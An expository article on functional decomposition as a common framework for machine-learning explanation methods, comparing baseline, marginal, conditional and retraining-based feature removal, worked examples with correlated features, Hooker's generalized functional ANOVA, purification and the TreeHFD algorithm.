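# Functional Decomposition as a Unifying Framework for Explanation Methods

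## Splitting a prediction into main effects and interactions

A supervised machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a number such as a price, a risk score or the probability of a class. Most modern models are too complicated for anyone to tell from the formula what a given feature does, so researchers have built methods that score features after training. Occlusion blanks out part of an input and records how the output changes. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and records how much worse the model's predictions become. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features using a rule from game theory.

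Functional decomposition is older than these explanation methods. It rewrites the model as the sum of a constant, one term for each feature, and one term for each combination of features. The scores from many explanation methods are different sums of these terms, which largely explains why they conflict.

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often met explanations that disagreed. One recalled a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. All but one accepted that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which features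 matter most, in what order and in which direction. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary heuristic, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of these conflicts to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. The decomposition starts from the definition of an absent feature, which they argue is often the most important choice in game-theoretic methods.

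### From reduced predictions to components

Let F be the model, D the set of all its d features, S a subset of D, and −S the remaining features. Models usually need a value for every feature, so predicting from the features in S alone requires a rule for filling in those in −S, such as using fixed replacement values or averaging over values from the data. Any such rule gives a reduced prediction F_S that depends only on the features in S. F_D is the model itself, and F_∅ is a constant, the prediction when every feature is missing.

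A reduced prediction still mixes several things together. F_12, with features 1 and 2 kept, contains whatever feature 1 does alone, whatever feature 2 does alone, and whatever the two do only in combination. To isolate the last part, subtract the others:

f_S = F_S − Σ f_T, summing over all strict subsets T of S.

The recursion computes each component f_S by subtracting the components of all proper subsets of S from F_S. It starts with f_∅ = F_∅, then gives the main effects, such as f_1 = F_1 − f_∅, and then the interactions, such as f_12 = F_12 − f_1 − f_2 − f_∅. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole account of explanation methods on this recursion.

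There is also a closed form that skips the intermediate steps. Substituting the main effects into the last equation gives f_12 = F_12 − F_1 − F_2 + F_∅. The constant returns with a plus sign because F_1 and F_2 both contain it, so subtracting the two of them takes it away once too often. For larger sets the same correction repeats with alternating signs, the pattern that mathematicians call inclusion and exclusion:

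f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F_T, summing over all subsets T of S, including S itself.

We can check the formula by adding up the components of every subset of a set U. Each F_T appears once for every set between T and U, and the plus and minus signs cancel unless T is U. So the components inside U add up to F_U, and all the components add up to F.

A functional decomposition has one component for every subset of the features, so a model with d features has 2^d components. Ten features give one constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairwise interactions, 120 three-way interactions and so on, for a total of 1,024. Thirty features give more than a billion. That is too many for a person to read, so explanation methods have to compress them, and they do so in different ways.

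### Why the removal rule has to come first

Any function can trivially be split into such a sum, because we can choose the lower-order terms arbitrarily and let the last term, which involves every feature, make up the difference. Molnar's textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives an example with a three-feature model, where the constant is 0.12 and the first main effect is 2x1 plus the number of shoes the reader owns. The sum still equals the model's prediction because the three-way term subtracts the number of shoes.

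The problem is harder to spot in less contrived examples. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses the logical AND of two features, which equals 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, then F_∅, F_1 and F_2 are all 0 at the input (1,1), and the interaction accounts for the entire prediction. If removal means averaging over the four possible inputs, all equally likely, then F_∅ is 1/4 and F_1 and F_2 are 1/2, so the constant, the two main effects and the interaction are 1/4 each. Both decompositions sum to the same model's prediction of 1, but an analyst using the first would report that neither feature does anything by itself, and one using the second would report that each has a clear effect of its own.

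Lengerich and colleagues conclude that an interaction has no meaning without a specified data distribution, and they prefer to use the data's true distribution. The first claim seems hard to dispute, but the preference is more debatable because users sometimes want to compare against an input of all zeros.

Once the rule is fixed, only one decomposition is possible. For every subset S, the components for S and all its subsets must add up to F_S, whereas the decomposition with the shoes only had to get the grand total right. F_∅ determines f_∅, then F_1 determines f_1, and so on up to the full set.

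A reasonable rule also cannot create interactions that the model lacks. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, studied rules that remove features one at a time and give the same result in any order. Replacing features with fixed values meets both conditions, and so does averaging over them when the features are independent. They proved that if F can be written without a term that joins a given group of features, the components for that group and for every larger set containing it are zero. Such rules can therefore move credit between the terms of the AND function, but they never assign an interaction to a model that only adds up its features.

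### Explanation games and Möbius coefficients

Game theorists reached the same arithmetic by studying cooperative games. A cooperative game lists a payoff for each group of players who might work together. If the players are features, it is called an explanation game, which is a function v that assigns a number v(S) to each subset S of the features. In the local game, v(S) is the reduced prediction F_S at one input. Other games describe the model as a whole by setting v(S) to the variance of F_S or to the negative of its loss.

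The Möbius coefficient m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset accounts for:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summing over all subsets T of S.

Economists call the term m(S) the Harsanyi dividend. For two features, m(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), which compares the pair's joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. A positive value indicates synergy and a negative value indicates redundancy. The logical OR is an example of redundancy when removing a feature means setting it to 0. At the input (1,1), either feature alone brings the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so m(12) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

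If we substitute the local game v(S) = F_S(x) for the explained input x, the right-hand side of this formula becomes the closed form of the component, so m(S) = f_S(x). Fumagalli and colleagues state this as a corollary and note that both sides of the equality are instances of one theorem, which Gian-Carlo Rota published in 1964. The only difference is that f_S is a function defined at every possible input, and m(S) is its value at x.

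Treating the components of a prediction as the Möbius coefficients of a cooperative game is a small step mathematically, but it lets results about games apply to explanations. For instance, the Shapley value splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the features in its set, so a Shapley-based explanation scores each feature by adding up its shares of the components.

### A worked example

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate their scheme with the function

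F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3,

where the three features are independent and each has mean zero. Take the input (1,1,1), for which the prediction is 5, and remove features by averaging over them. Any term that mentions a removed feature then averages to zero, so F_S is simply what remains of the formula after crossing those terms out.

| Features kept | Reduced prediction F_S | v(S) at (1,1,1) | Component f_S | m(S) |
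|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x1 | 1 | x1 | 1 |
| 2 | x2 | 1 | x2 | 1 |
| 3 | x3 | 1 | x3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | x1 + x2 + x1x2 | 3 | x1x2 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | x1 + x3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | x2 + x3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | the full model | 5 | x1x2x3 | 1 |

The last column follows from the eight values of v alone, without a look at the formula. Since v(∅) is 0, the main effects are 1 each. Features 1 and 2 together give m(12) = 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, whereas features 1 and 3 give m(13) = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and features 2 and 3 likewise. For all three,

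m(123) = 5 − 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 1.

Five components are non-zero, each equals 1, and they add up to the prediction.

This toy model produces the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues heard about. A method that credits each feature with only its main effect gives all three a score of 1. A method that removes one feature from the complete input and records the drop gives features 1 and 2 a score of 5 − 2 = 3 each, but gives feature 3 a score of 5 − 3 = 2. Feature 3 therefore ties for first under one method and comes last under the other. Neither method is wrong, but the second counts interactions, and feature 3 takes part in fewer of them.

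The terms of the formula match the components because each feature has a mean of zero. Suppose each feature averages 1 instead, with the model and the input unchanged. The input (1,1,1) is then the average case, so all eight reduced predictions equal 5. The constant equals the whole prediction, and every main effect and interaction at that input is zero. These zeros are correct if the components are meant to show how the input's departure from the average changed the prediction, because this input is the average.

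### Where the decomposition came from

Statisticians call this expansion the functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, because the variance of F splits into the variances of its components when the features are independent. They usually trace it to Wassily Hoeffding, and Art Owen's lecture slides *Understanding functions by sampling, part I* (2012) date it to 1948. Hoeffding's paper from that year, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, concerns U-statistics, which average a fixed function over all ways of picking a few observations from a sample. According to Fisher and van Zwet's memoir *Wassily Hoeffding*, the decomposition of an arbitrary function came later, in an unpublished 1961 paper by Hoeffding. Ilya Sobol′ also worked with the expansion, and Sobol′ (2001) recalls an earlier, more descriptive name for it, "decomposition into summands of different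 dimensions".

Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, used sums of low-dimensional functions to estimate an unknown relationship from data. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the condition now called hierarchical orthogonality to Stone's work. It requires a component to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. Giles Hooker applied the decomposition to black-box models in 2004 to measure how much a learned function depends on interactions. He extended it to dependent features in 2007.

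The link to game theory developed in stages. In 2014, Owen used the Shapley value to divide the components' variances among the features, and Owen and Prieur extended this to dependent features in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016). In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), Herren and Hahn wrote the terms behind SHAP as Harsanyi dividends and showed that these terms are the functional ANOVA components when the features are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues extended the link to other rules for removing features, to groups of features, and to games about the whole model.

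### Four questions to ask of any method

In the scheme of Fumagalli and colleagues, a user picks an explanation method by answering four questions:

1. How does the method remove a feature: with a fixed baseline value, by averaging over the removed features' own joint distribution (marginal removal), or by averaging over their distribution given the features kept (conditional removal)?
2. How much of the interactions with other features enters the score: none (a pure effect), a share (partial) or all (full)?
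3. Does the score belong to one feature, to a group acting together, or to the interaction within a group?
4. Does it explain a single prediction or the model's behaviour in general?

Although occlusion of single features comes from image recognition and permutation importance from random forests, both methods score individual features and count their interactions in full. Occlusion removes features using a baseline and explains one prediction, whereas permutation importance uses marginal removal and describes the whole model through its loss.

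## Three ways to remove a feature from a prediction

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk of default from a customer's income and savings, and we want its prediction for one applicant from savings alone. Baseline removal replaces the applicant's income with a fixed value, such as the median. Marginal removal substitutes the incomes of many other customers, one at a time, and averages the predictions. Conditional removal does the same but uses only customers whose savings are close to the applicant's, since people with similar savings tend to have similar incomes.

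Write X for a random input from the data, b for the fixed baseline and E for an average. Fumagalli and colleagues then define the reduced prediction as

- F_S(x) = F(x_S, b_−S) for baseline removal,
- F_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X_−S)] for marginal removal,
- F_S(x) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S] for conditional removal.

Marginal removal preserves the relationships among the removed features but breaks any relationship between them and the features in S. Papers on SHAP often call it "interventional" and call conditional removal "observational".

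Baseline removal needs one reference input and one model call. Marginal removal needs a sample of inputs, but not their labels, and one model call for each input; Fumagalli and colleagues use 512 inputs. Conditional removal needs the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, which is different for every subset S. Few datasets contain many rows that match the explained input on several features at once, so analysts have to estimate these distributions, and this is usually the hardest part.

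### When the rules agree

Fumagalli and colleagues prove three equivalences. If F is linear, marginal removal equals baseline removal with the baseline at the features' means, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If the features are independent, the kept features carry no information about the removed ones, so conditional removal equals marginal removal. If the features are independent and F is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature while the others stay fixed, all three rules agree when the baseline is at the means. For example, the product x1x2 is multilinear, and its mean is the product of the features' means when they are independent.

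The last equivalence can fail when F is not multilinear or when the features are correlated. If the features have mean 0 and variance 1, the baseline gives a constant F_∅ of 0 for F = x1², while averaging gives 1. For F = x1x2 with a correlation of 0.5 between the features, the baseline again gives 0, while averaging gives 0.5.

Averaging baseline removal over many baselines drawn from the data also gives marginal removal. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this the random baseline approach. They warn against confusing it with sampling each removed feature separately, as some earlier work did. If two binary features x1 and x2 are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally likely, their product averages 1/2 over the data but 1/4 when we sample the features separately.

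### A linear model with correlated features

Let F = x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.5. Conditional removal of feature 2 replaces x2 with its mean given x1, E[X2 | X1 = x1] = 0.5x1, which gives F_1 = x1 + 0.5x1 = 1.5x1. Marginal removal replaces x2 with its overall mean of zero, which gives F_1 = x1. The recursion then gives the remaining terms of the decomposition.

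| Component | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| f_∅ | 0 | 0 |
| f_1 | x1 | 1.5x1 |
| f_2 | x2 | 1.5x2 |
| f_12 | 0 | −0.5(x1 + x2) |

At the input (1,1) the prediction is 2. Marginal removal splits it into 1 + 1, and conditional removal into 1.5 + 1.5 − 1. Each conditional main effect includes what the feature implies about the other feature, so the two main effects count the shared information twice, and the interaction subtracts the excess. This interaction is spurious, because the model only adds its inputs. For a general correlation ρ, the conditional main effects are (1 + ρ)x1 and (1 + ρ)x2 and the interaction is −ρ(x1 + x2), so the spurious term grows with the correlation. The next section covers some alternative decompositions that remove it.

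If the second feature is dropped from the model, so that F = x1, and the data stay the same, marginal removal assigns no effect to feature 2. Under conditional removal, F_2 = E[X1 | X2 = x2] = 0.5x2, so the unused feature has a main effect of 0.5x2, which an interaction of −0.5x2 cancels in the total. The Shapley value for feature 2 adds half of that interaction to its main effect, giving 0.25x2.

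Stronger correlations make this worse. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider F = x1 for two binary features that are always equal. At (1,1) the prediction exceeds its average by 1/2, and the conditional Shapley values give each feature 1/4, so the unused copy gets as much credit as the feature in the formula. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated three relevant features and one noise feature, and at a correlation of 0.9 all four had equally high main effects under conditional removal. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove a version of this for models that predict the time until an event. A feature with no effect of its own can appear to have an effect that changes over time because it correlates with a feature that does have one.

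### Impossible inputs or credit for unused features

The dispute over these rules goes back to the original SHAP paper (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which defined the reduced prediction by conditional removal. Conditional averages were hard to compute, so the paper's KernelSHAP algorithm assumed independent features and used marginal averages as an approximation. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) sought a more accurate approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that marginal averages were the right definition.

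The main objection to marginal removal is that it queries the model at inputs that never occur. The mortgage data that Aas and colleagues used include each customer's lowest and highest checking account balance over a year. Marginal removal can pair one customer's highest balance with another's lowest, creating an account whose minimum exceeds its maximum. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) point out that models can give spurious predictions far from their training data, which would distort the Shapley values.

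In this dataset, features that were nearly independent of the rest had similar Shapley values under both rules, but strongly correlated features had very different values. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted default risk most under conditional removal lowered it most under marginal removal.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. They distinguish a customer's real characteristics from the numbers fed into the model, and note that only those numbers cause the output. To measure the effect of one input, we should set it to its value and leave the other inputs as they would otherwise have been. In causal notation this is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the model's output, and it equals the marginal formula. Observing X_S = x_S, rather than setting it, also changes what we expect of the other inputs, so conditional removal mixes a feature's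 own effect with the effects of its correlates. The argument doesn't depend on how income and savings influence each other in the world.

Crediting an unused feature doesn't break the Shapley value's dummy axiom, by which a player who never adds anything receives nothing. The axiom applies to the game v, as Janzing and colleagues explain, and in the conditional game feature 2 does add something, because learning x2 changes the expected prediction. So the theorem holds, but it no longer guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets no credit, as most users would want. Aas and colleagues themselves write that a nonzero value for a feature without influence on the prediction would be "very odd".

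A good argument for conditional removal is that it gives the same explanation to models that return the same output for every input that occurs. With the two binary features that are always equal, F = x1 and G = x2 are two such models. Marginal removal instead gives all the credit to feature 1 in F and to feature 2 in G. The difference between F and G matters to an engineer who wants to know what will happen if the sensor behind feature 2 fails, but not to someone who only cares about predictions for real customers.

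The early experiments do little to settle the choice between conditional and marginal removal, because each group measured error against its own definition of the true values. Aas and colleagues defined the true Shapley values by conditional removal. On ten skewed, dependent features, their best method had a mean absolute error of 0.199, against 1.182 for KernelSHAP. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal removal came closer to this target because, for a linear model, it computes exactly that quantity.

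Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right rule depends on the application. Their example for explanations that are "true to the model" is a bank's loan decision. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten top-ranked features with their averages and measured the drop in the predicted log odds of default. The log odds dropped much further with the marginal ranking. This is not surprising, since changing a feature that the model does not use cannot change its output. But an applicant who wants a different decision from this model does need such a ranking.

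Chen and colleagues illustrate being "true to the data" with gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the true 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional removal gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. However, marginal values worked about as well with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. At least for linear models, then, a better choice of model can substitute for conditional removal.

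In another experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under conditional removal. Chen and colleagues suggest that such credit could help to detect bias by showing that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. Sundararajan and Najmi treat the same behaviour as a danger, because an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses the excluded feature. Computing both conditional and marginal values would help, because conditional credit without marginal credit suggests that the model uses only correlates of the feature.

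Adding body mass index to the list of features also lowered the conditional scores of the other four, although the model had not changed. An analyst who uses conditional removal therefore has to decide which unused features to include, a choice that marginal removal does not require.

For questions about one model, marginal removal seems the better default, unless the correlations are so strong that most of the queried inputs are impossible. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers a compromise that uses the density of the data alongside the model's output, and guarantees zero credit only to a feature that affects neither. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another, which intervenes on the real features instead of the model's inputs. Even when F = x1, x2 gets credit if it causes x1, because setting x2 also changes x1, but it gets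 none if the two only share a common cause.

Practitioners have not settled on one removal rule either. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes that TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, uses marginal removal. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, call the conditional version standard. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "SHAP value" alone which rule was used.

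### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a baseline to either kind of averaging. They prove that, apart from some technical conditions, Shapley values with baseline removal are the only attributions that satisfy a particular set of axioms about the model itself. One axiom requires zero attribution for any feature the model does not use. Another, demand monotonicity, requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower that feature's attribution. They show that conditional removal can violate both axioms.

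A baseline also lets users choose the comparison. A rejected loan applicant cannot become younger, so Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age and different values for the features that the applicant could change. Age then gets no credit, because removing a feature whose value equals its baseline value doesn't change the prediction, so every component that contains that feature is zero.

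The same property can mislead when a feature matches the baseline by accident. With an all-black image as the baseline, black pixels can never receive credit, even if the model recognises an object by its dark parts. Baseline removal also shares the main weakness of marginal removal, since an image that mixes original pixels with black ones may be unlike anything in the training data. Often there is no natural baseline, in which case Sundararajan and Najmi recommend averaging over random baselines, which amounts to marginal removal.

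Averaging can also give different scores to two features that have equal values and that the model treats alike. This happens under both marginal and conditional removal for F = x1 + x2 at the input (2,2), when the features are independent and have different means. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the feature further from its mean contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average. They seem right if the prediction is being compared with the average prediction.

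### Estimating conditional distributions

The most direct estimate of a conditional average uses only the data rows that match the explained input on the kept features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when every value of the explained input is unique in the data. Matching on any one feature then leaves only the input itself, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit for the prediction, and all features end up with equal Shapley values. They tested this on a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. The seven unused features received credit, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Accepting approximate matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

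Aas and colleagues compared several less fragile estimates. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives the conditional distributions by formula. Another fills in the removed features from real data rows, giving more weight to rows that resemble the explained input. This works well with up to about three kept features, but with more, too few rows are close to the input. They therefore combined the two methods, using the normal formula for larger subsets. On the ten skewed features, the combination had an error of 0.199, compared with 0.377 for the normal formula alone and 0.307 for the weighted rows alone.

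All these methods estimate a distribution and then average the model's predictions over it. Regression can estimate F_S without the distribution. The conditional average is the prediction of F(X) from X_S that minimizes mean squared error, so any regression model that predicts F's outputs from the features in S is an estimate of F_S. Analysts can fit a separate regression for each subset (254 regressions for eight features) or a single one that handles every subset by masking the missing features. According to Olsen and Christensen, separate regressions have tended to be more accurate, but fitting a neural network for each subset took too long to be practical.

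Olsen and Christensen avoid the repeated training with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a table of examples as input and predicts new rows in a single pass, so moving to another subset only requires a different table. They tested it on eight normally distributed features and a model with non-linear interactions. Methods that assume a normal or similar distribution were the most accurate, but that assumption was nearly correct here, and they became notably worse when the researchers changed the distribution. TabPFN beat the other regression methods. Across all the simulated and real datasets, it was usually the best method and otherwise came close to the best in a fraction of the time. The researchers used only datasets with few features because they computed every subset exactly.

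### Retraining as a fourth rule

We can also train a new model without the removed features and use its prediction as F_S, instead of filling in the missing values. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) lists retraining as a separate removal rule. One example it gives is LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), which measures how much worse the predictions become when a model is trained without one feature. Retraining requires the original labels and a full training run for every subset, but it never evaluates a model on an impossible input.

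For an ideal model, retraining and conditional removal give the same predictions. Suppose F(x) is the true average outcome for inputs equal to x. Averaging F over the removed features given the kept ones then yields the true average outcome given the kept features alone, which is what an ideal retrained model would predict. Real models differ from this ideal, and retraining can also change how a model uses the remaining features. If two features are duplicates and the model uses only one, removing either and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the other. Retraining therefore helps in deciding whether a feature is worth collecting, but it cannot show which duplicate the existing model uses.

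## What counts as a pure effect when features are correlated

An interaction should contain only the joint effect of its features, and nothing that could be predicted from one of them alone. Applying the recursion to conditional averages achieves this when features are independent but not when they are correlated, so it can produce a nonzero interaction for a model that only adds its inputs.

Two features are enough to see the problem. Suppose F = f_∅ + f_1 + f_2 + f_12, where the main effects average to zero and f_12 averages to zero at every fixed value of either feature. The conditional average of F given feature 1 is then

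F_1(x1) = f_∅ + f_1(x1) + E[f_2(X2) | X1 = x1].

With independent features, the last term is zero, and F_1 − f_∅ is the main effect of feature 1. If the features are correlated, the last term is the expected main effect of feature 2 given the value of feature 1, and the recursion wrongly includes it in the main effect of feature 1.

### Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA

Hooker's solution, from 2007, is to find all the components together instead of one after another. Among all functions g_S of the features in S, for every subset S, choose those that minimize

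E[(F(X) − Σ g_S(X_S))²],

subject to hierarchical orthogonality: each component must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features. An equivalent condition is that f_S averages to zero once we fix the values of any strict subset of S. If every subset may have a component, the smallest possible error is zero, so the constraint does the work of singling out one decomposition. Components that are not nested, such as two main effects, may still be correlated with each other. With independent features the solution is the ordinary functional ANOVA.

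The constraint also removes the spurious interaction. For F = x1 + x2, the components x1 and x2 satisfy it, so f_12 is zero. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) proves a general version for trees. If a tree's prediction is a function of one group of features plus a function of another, any component whose features do not all belong to one of the groups is zero. Features that the tree ignores get no components, as under marginal removal.

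Adding an unused feature leaves Hooker's decomposition unchanged, because the existing components still satisfy every constraint. The decomposition shares this property with marginal removal but not with conditional removal. Like conditional removal, however, it averages only over inputs that occur.

When x1 and x2 are almost identical in the data, conditional removal has the advantage of explaining F = x1 and G = x2 similarly, whereas the decomposition, like marginal removal, explains them differently.

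### The product of two correlated features

Let F = x1x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ = 0.5. Fumagalli and colleagues give the marginal and conditional components of this model, and Bénard gives the generalized ones.

To find the generalized main effects by hand, try f_1 = a(x1² − 1) and f_2 = a(x2² − 1). The conditional average of F given x1 is 0.5x1², and the conditional average of X2² − 1 is 0.25(x1² − 1). The equation for F_1 becomes

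0.5x1² = 0.5 + a(x1² − 1) + 0.25a(x1² − 1),

so 1.25a = 0.5 and a = 0.4. For a general correlation, a = ρ/(1 + ρ²).

| | Marginal | Conditional | Generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_∅ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f_1 | −0.5 | 0.5(x1² − 1) | 0.4(x1² − 1) |
| f_2 | −0.5 | 0.5(x2² − 1) | 0.4(x2² − 1) |
| f_12 | x1x2 + 0.5 | x1x2 − 0.5(x1² + x2²) + 0.5 | x1x2 − 0.4(x1² + x2²) + 0.3 |
| Average of f_12 given x1 | 0.5x1² + 0.5 | −0.125(x1² − 1) | 0 |

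The last row is the test for a pure interaction. For the generalized entry, the average of X2² given x1 is 0.25x1² + 0.75, so the average of f_12 given x1 is 0.5x1² − 0.4x1² − 0.1x1² − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0. By symmetry, its average given x2 is also 0. The other two interactions fail the test because x1² alone predicts part of each. The conditional interaction has a correlation of −0.25 with its own main effect.

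A product can have main effects when its features are correlated. In that case x1x2 tends to be large whenever x1 is far from zero, so feature 1 alone predicts some of it. The two generalized main effects together account for 64% of the variance of F. Under marginal removal, the main effects are constants, and adding them to the constant term gives −0.5 for every input, although the average prediction is 0.5. The marginal decomposition is better for describing what the formula does with its inputs, and the generalized one for describing how the prediction varies across the data.

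### When the decomposition exists and is unique

As ρ approaches 1, each of the two generalized main effects approaches 0.5(x² − 1) and the interaction vanishes. When ρ = 1, the features are identical and F is x1², which we could assign to either feature or split between them in any proportion. Any uniqueness theorem therefore has to exclude such cases.

Stone's 1994 result requires the features to lie in a bounded box, with a joint density between two positive constants everywhere in that box. This excludes any dataset where some combinations of feature values are impossible, such as an account whose minimum balance exceeds its maximum. It also excludes normally distributed features, because they are unbounded.

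Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, replaced the box with a condition on dependence. For any split of the features into two groups, the joint density must be at least a fixed fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. The mean square of the components' sum is then at least a fixed fraction of the sum of their mean squares, so the components cannot cancel each other out. This makes the decomposition of F unique, because the difference between two decompositions would be a set of components that add up to zero, and each of them would have to be zero. Correlated normal features fail this condition too, since the ratio of the joint density to the product falls towards zero when x1 is very large and x2 is near zero.

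Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, need no density at all. They make two assumptions:

- Two groups of features share no information beyond what their common features provide, so no feature can be an exact function of others.
- A matrix that records the strongest possible correlation between functions of each pair of feature subsets, after removing what the subsets have in common, is positive definite.

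For two normal features, the second assumption only requires a correlation strictly between −1 and 1, so it covers the product example. The assumption becomes harder to meet as features are added, because its matrix has a row for every subset of features, though Il Idrissi and colleagues call their conditions "very mild". Working out the entries for three normal features with equal positive correlations shows that the matrix is positive definite only when the correlation is below 1/3. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that fails it may still have a unique decomposition.

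Their proof also shows that the inclusion-exclusion formula still holds if the reduced prediction F_S is the sum of the generalized components for all subsets of S. In the product example, this gives F_1 = 0.4x1² + 0.1 instead of the conditional average, 0.5x1². The conditional average is an orthogonal projection, which finds the function of x1 closest to F. The new F_1 is an oblique projection, which keeps the components that belong to feature 1 and deletes the others. Unlike the three removal rules, this projection gives no direct way to fill in the missing features.

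### Purification by moving averages

Computing the components is harder than defining them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), which uses Bénard's algorithm, still calls this "a difficult and open problem" in general. Each available method relies on some special structure.

The purification algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues works on models that are sums of tables, such as tree ensembles and additive models with pairwise terms. The table for a pair of features has one row for each value of feature 1 and one column for each value of feature 2. The algorithm computes the average of each row, weighted by how common its cells are, subtracts it from every cell in the row and adds it to the main effect of feature 1. It then does the same with the columns for feature 2. This usually makes the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats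 both steps until all the averages are zero. When interactions involve more than two features, it starts with the highest order and works down. The model's predictions stay the same throughout.

We can apply this to the logical AND of two binary features. Suppose the features are equal 80% of the time, with probability 0.4 each for (0,0) and (1,1) and 0.1 each for the other two inputs. Purification converges to an interaction of 0.1 where the features are equal and −0.4 where they differ. At the input (1,1), the three definitions split the prediction of 1 as follows:

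| Definition | Constant | Each main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Generalized | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

AND is a standard example of synergy, yet its conditional interaction here is negative, which would normally indicate redundancy. The redundancy comes from the data, where each feature largely predicts the other, so the two conditional main effects add up to more than the features' joint effect.

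Purification needs the probability of every cell. With a few binary features, we can estimate these probabilities by counting observations, but with many continuous features the joint distribution is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

### TreeHFD

Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm needs only the tree ensemble and a sample of data. It handles each tree separately:

1. Collect the values at which the tree splits each feature. They divide the feature's range into intervals, and combining the intervals gives a grid.
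2. Give each component one unknown value for each cell of its own grid. Consider only sets of features that occur together along a path in the tree, by default single features and pairs.
3. Choose these values by least squares, penalizing both errors in reproducing the tree and departures from the zero averages that hierarchical orthogonality requires.
4. Add up the components over all trees.

The method averages over grid cells rather than at exact feature values, so orthogonality holds exactly for the ideal decomposition of each tree but only approximately for the ensemble. The approximation is good if the data's density varies little within cells. Computing time grows linearly with the number of rows but can grow exponentially with tree depth, so the method suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees. For deep random forests, Bénard prunes the trees first.

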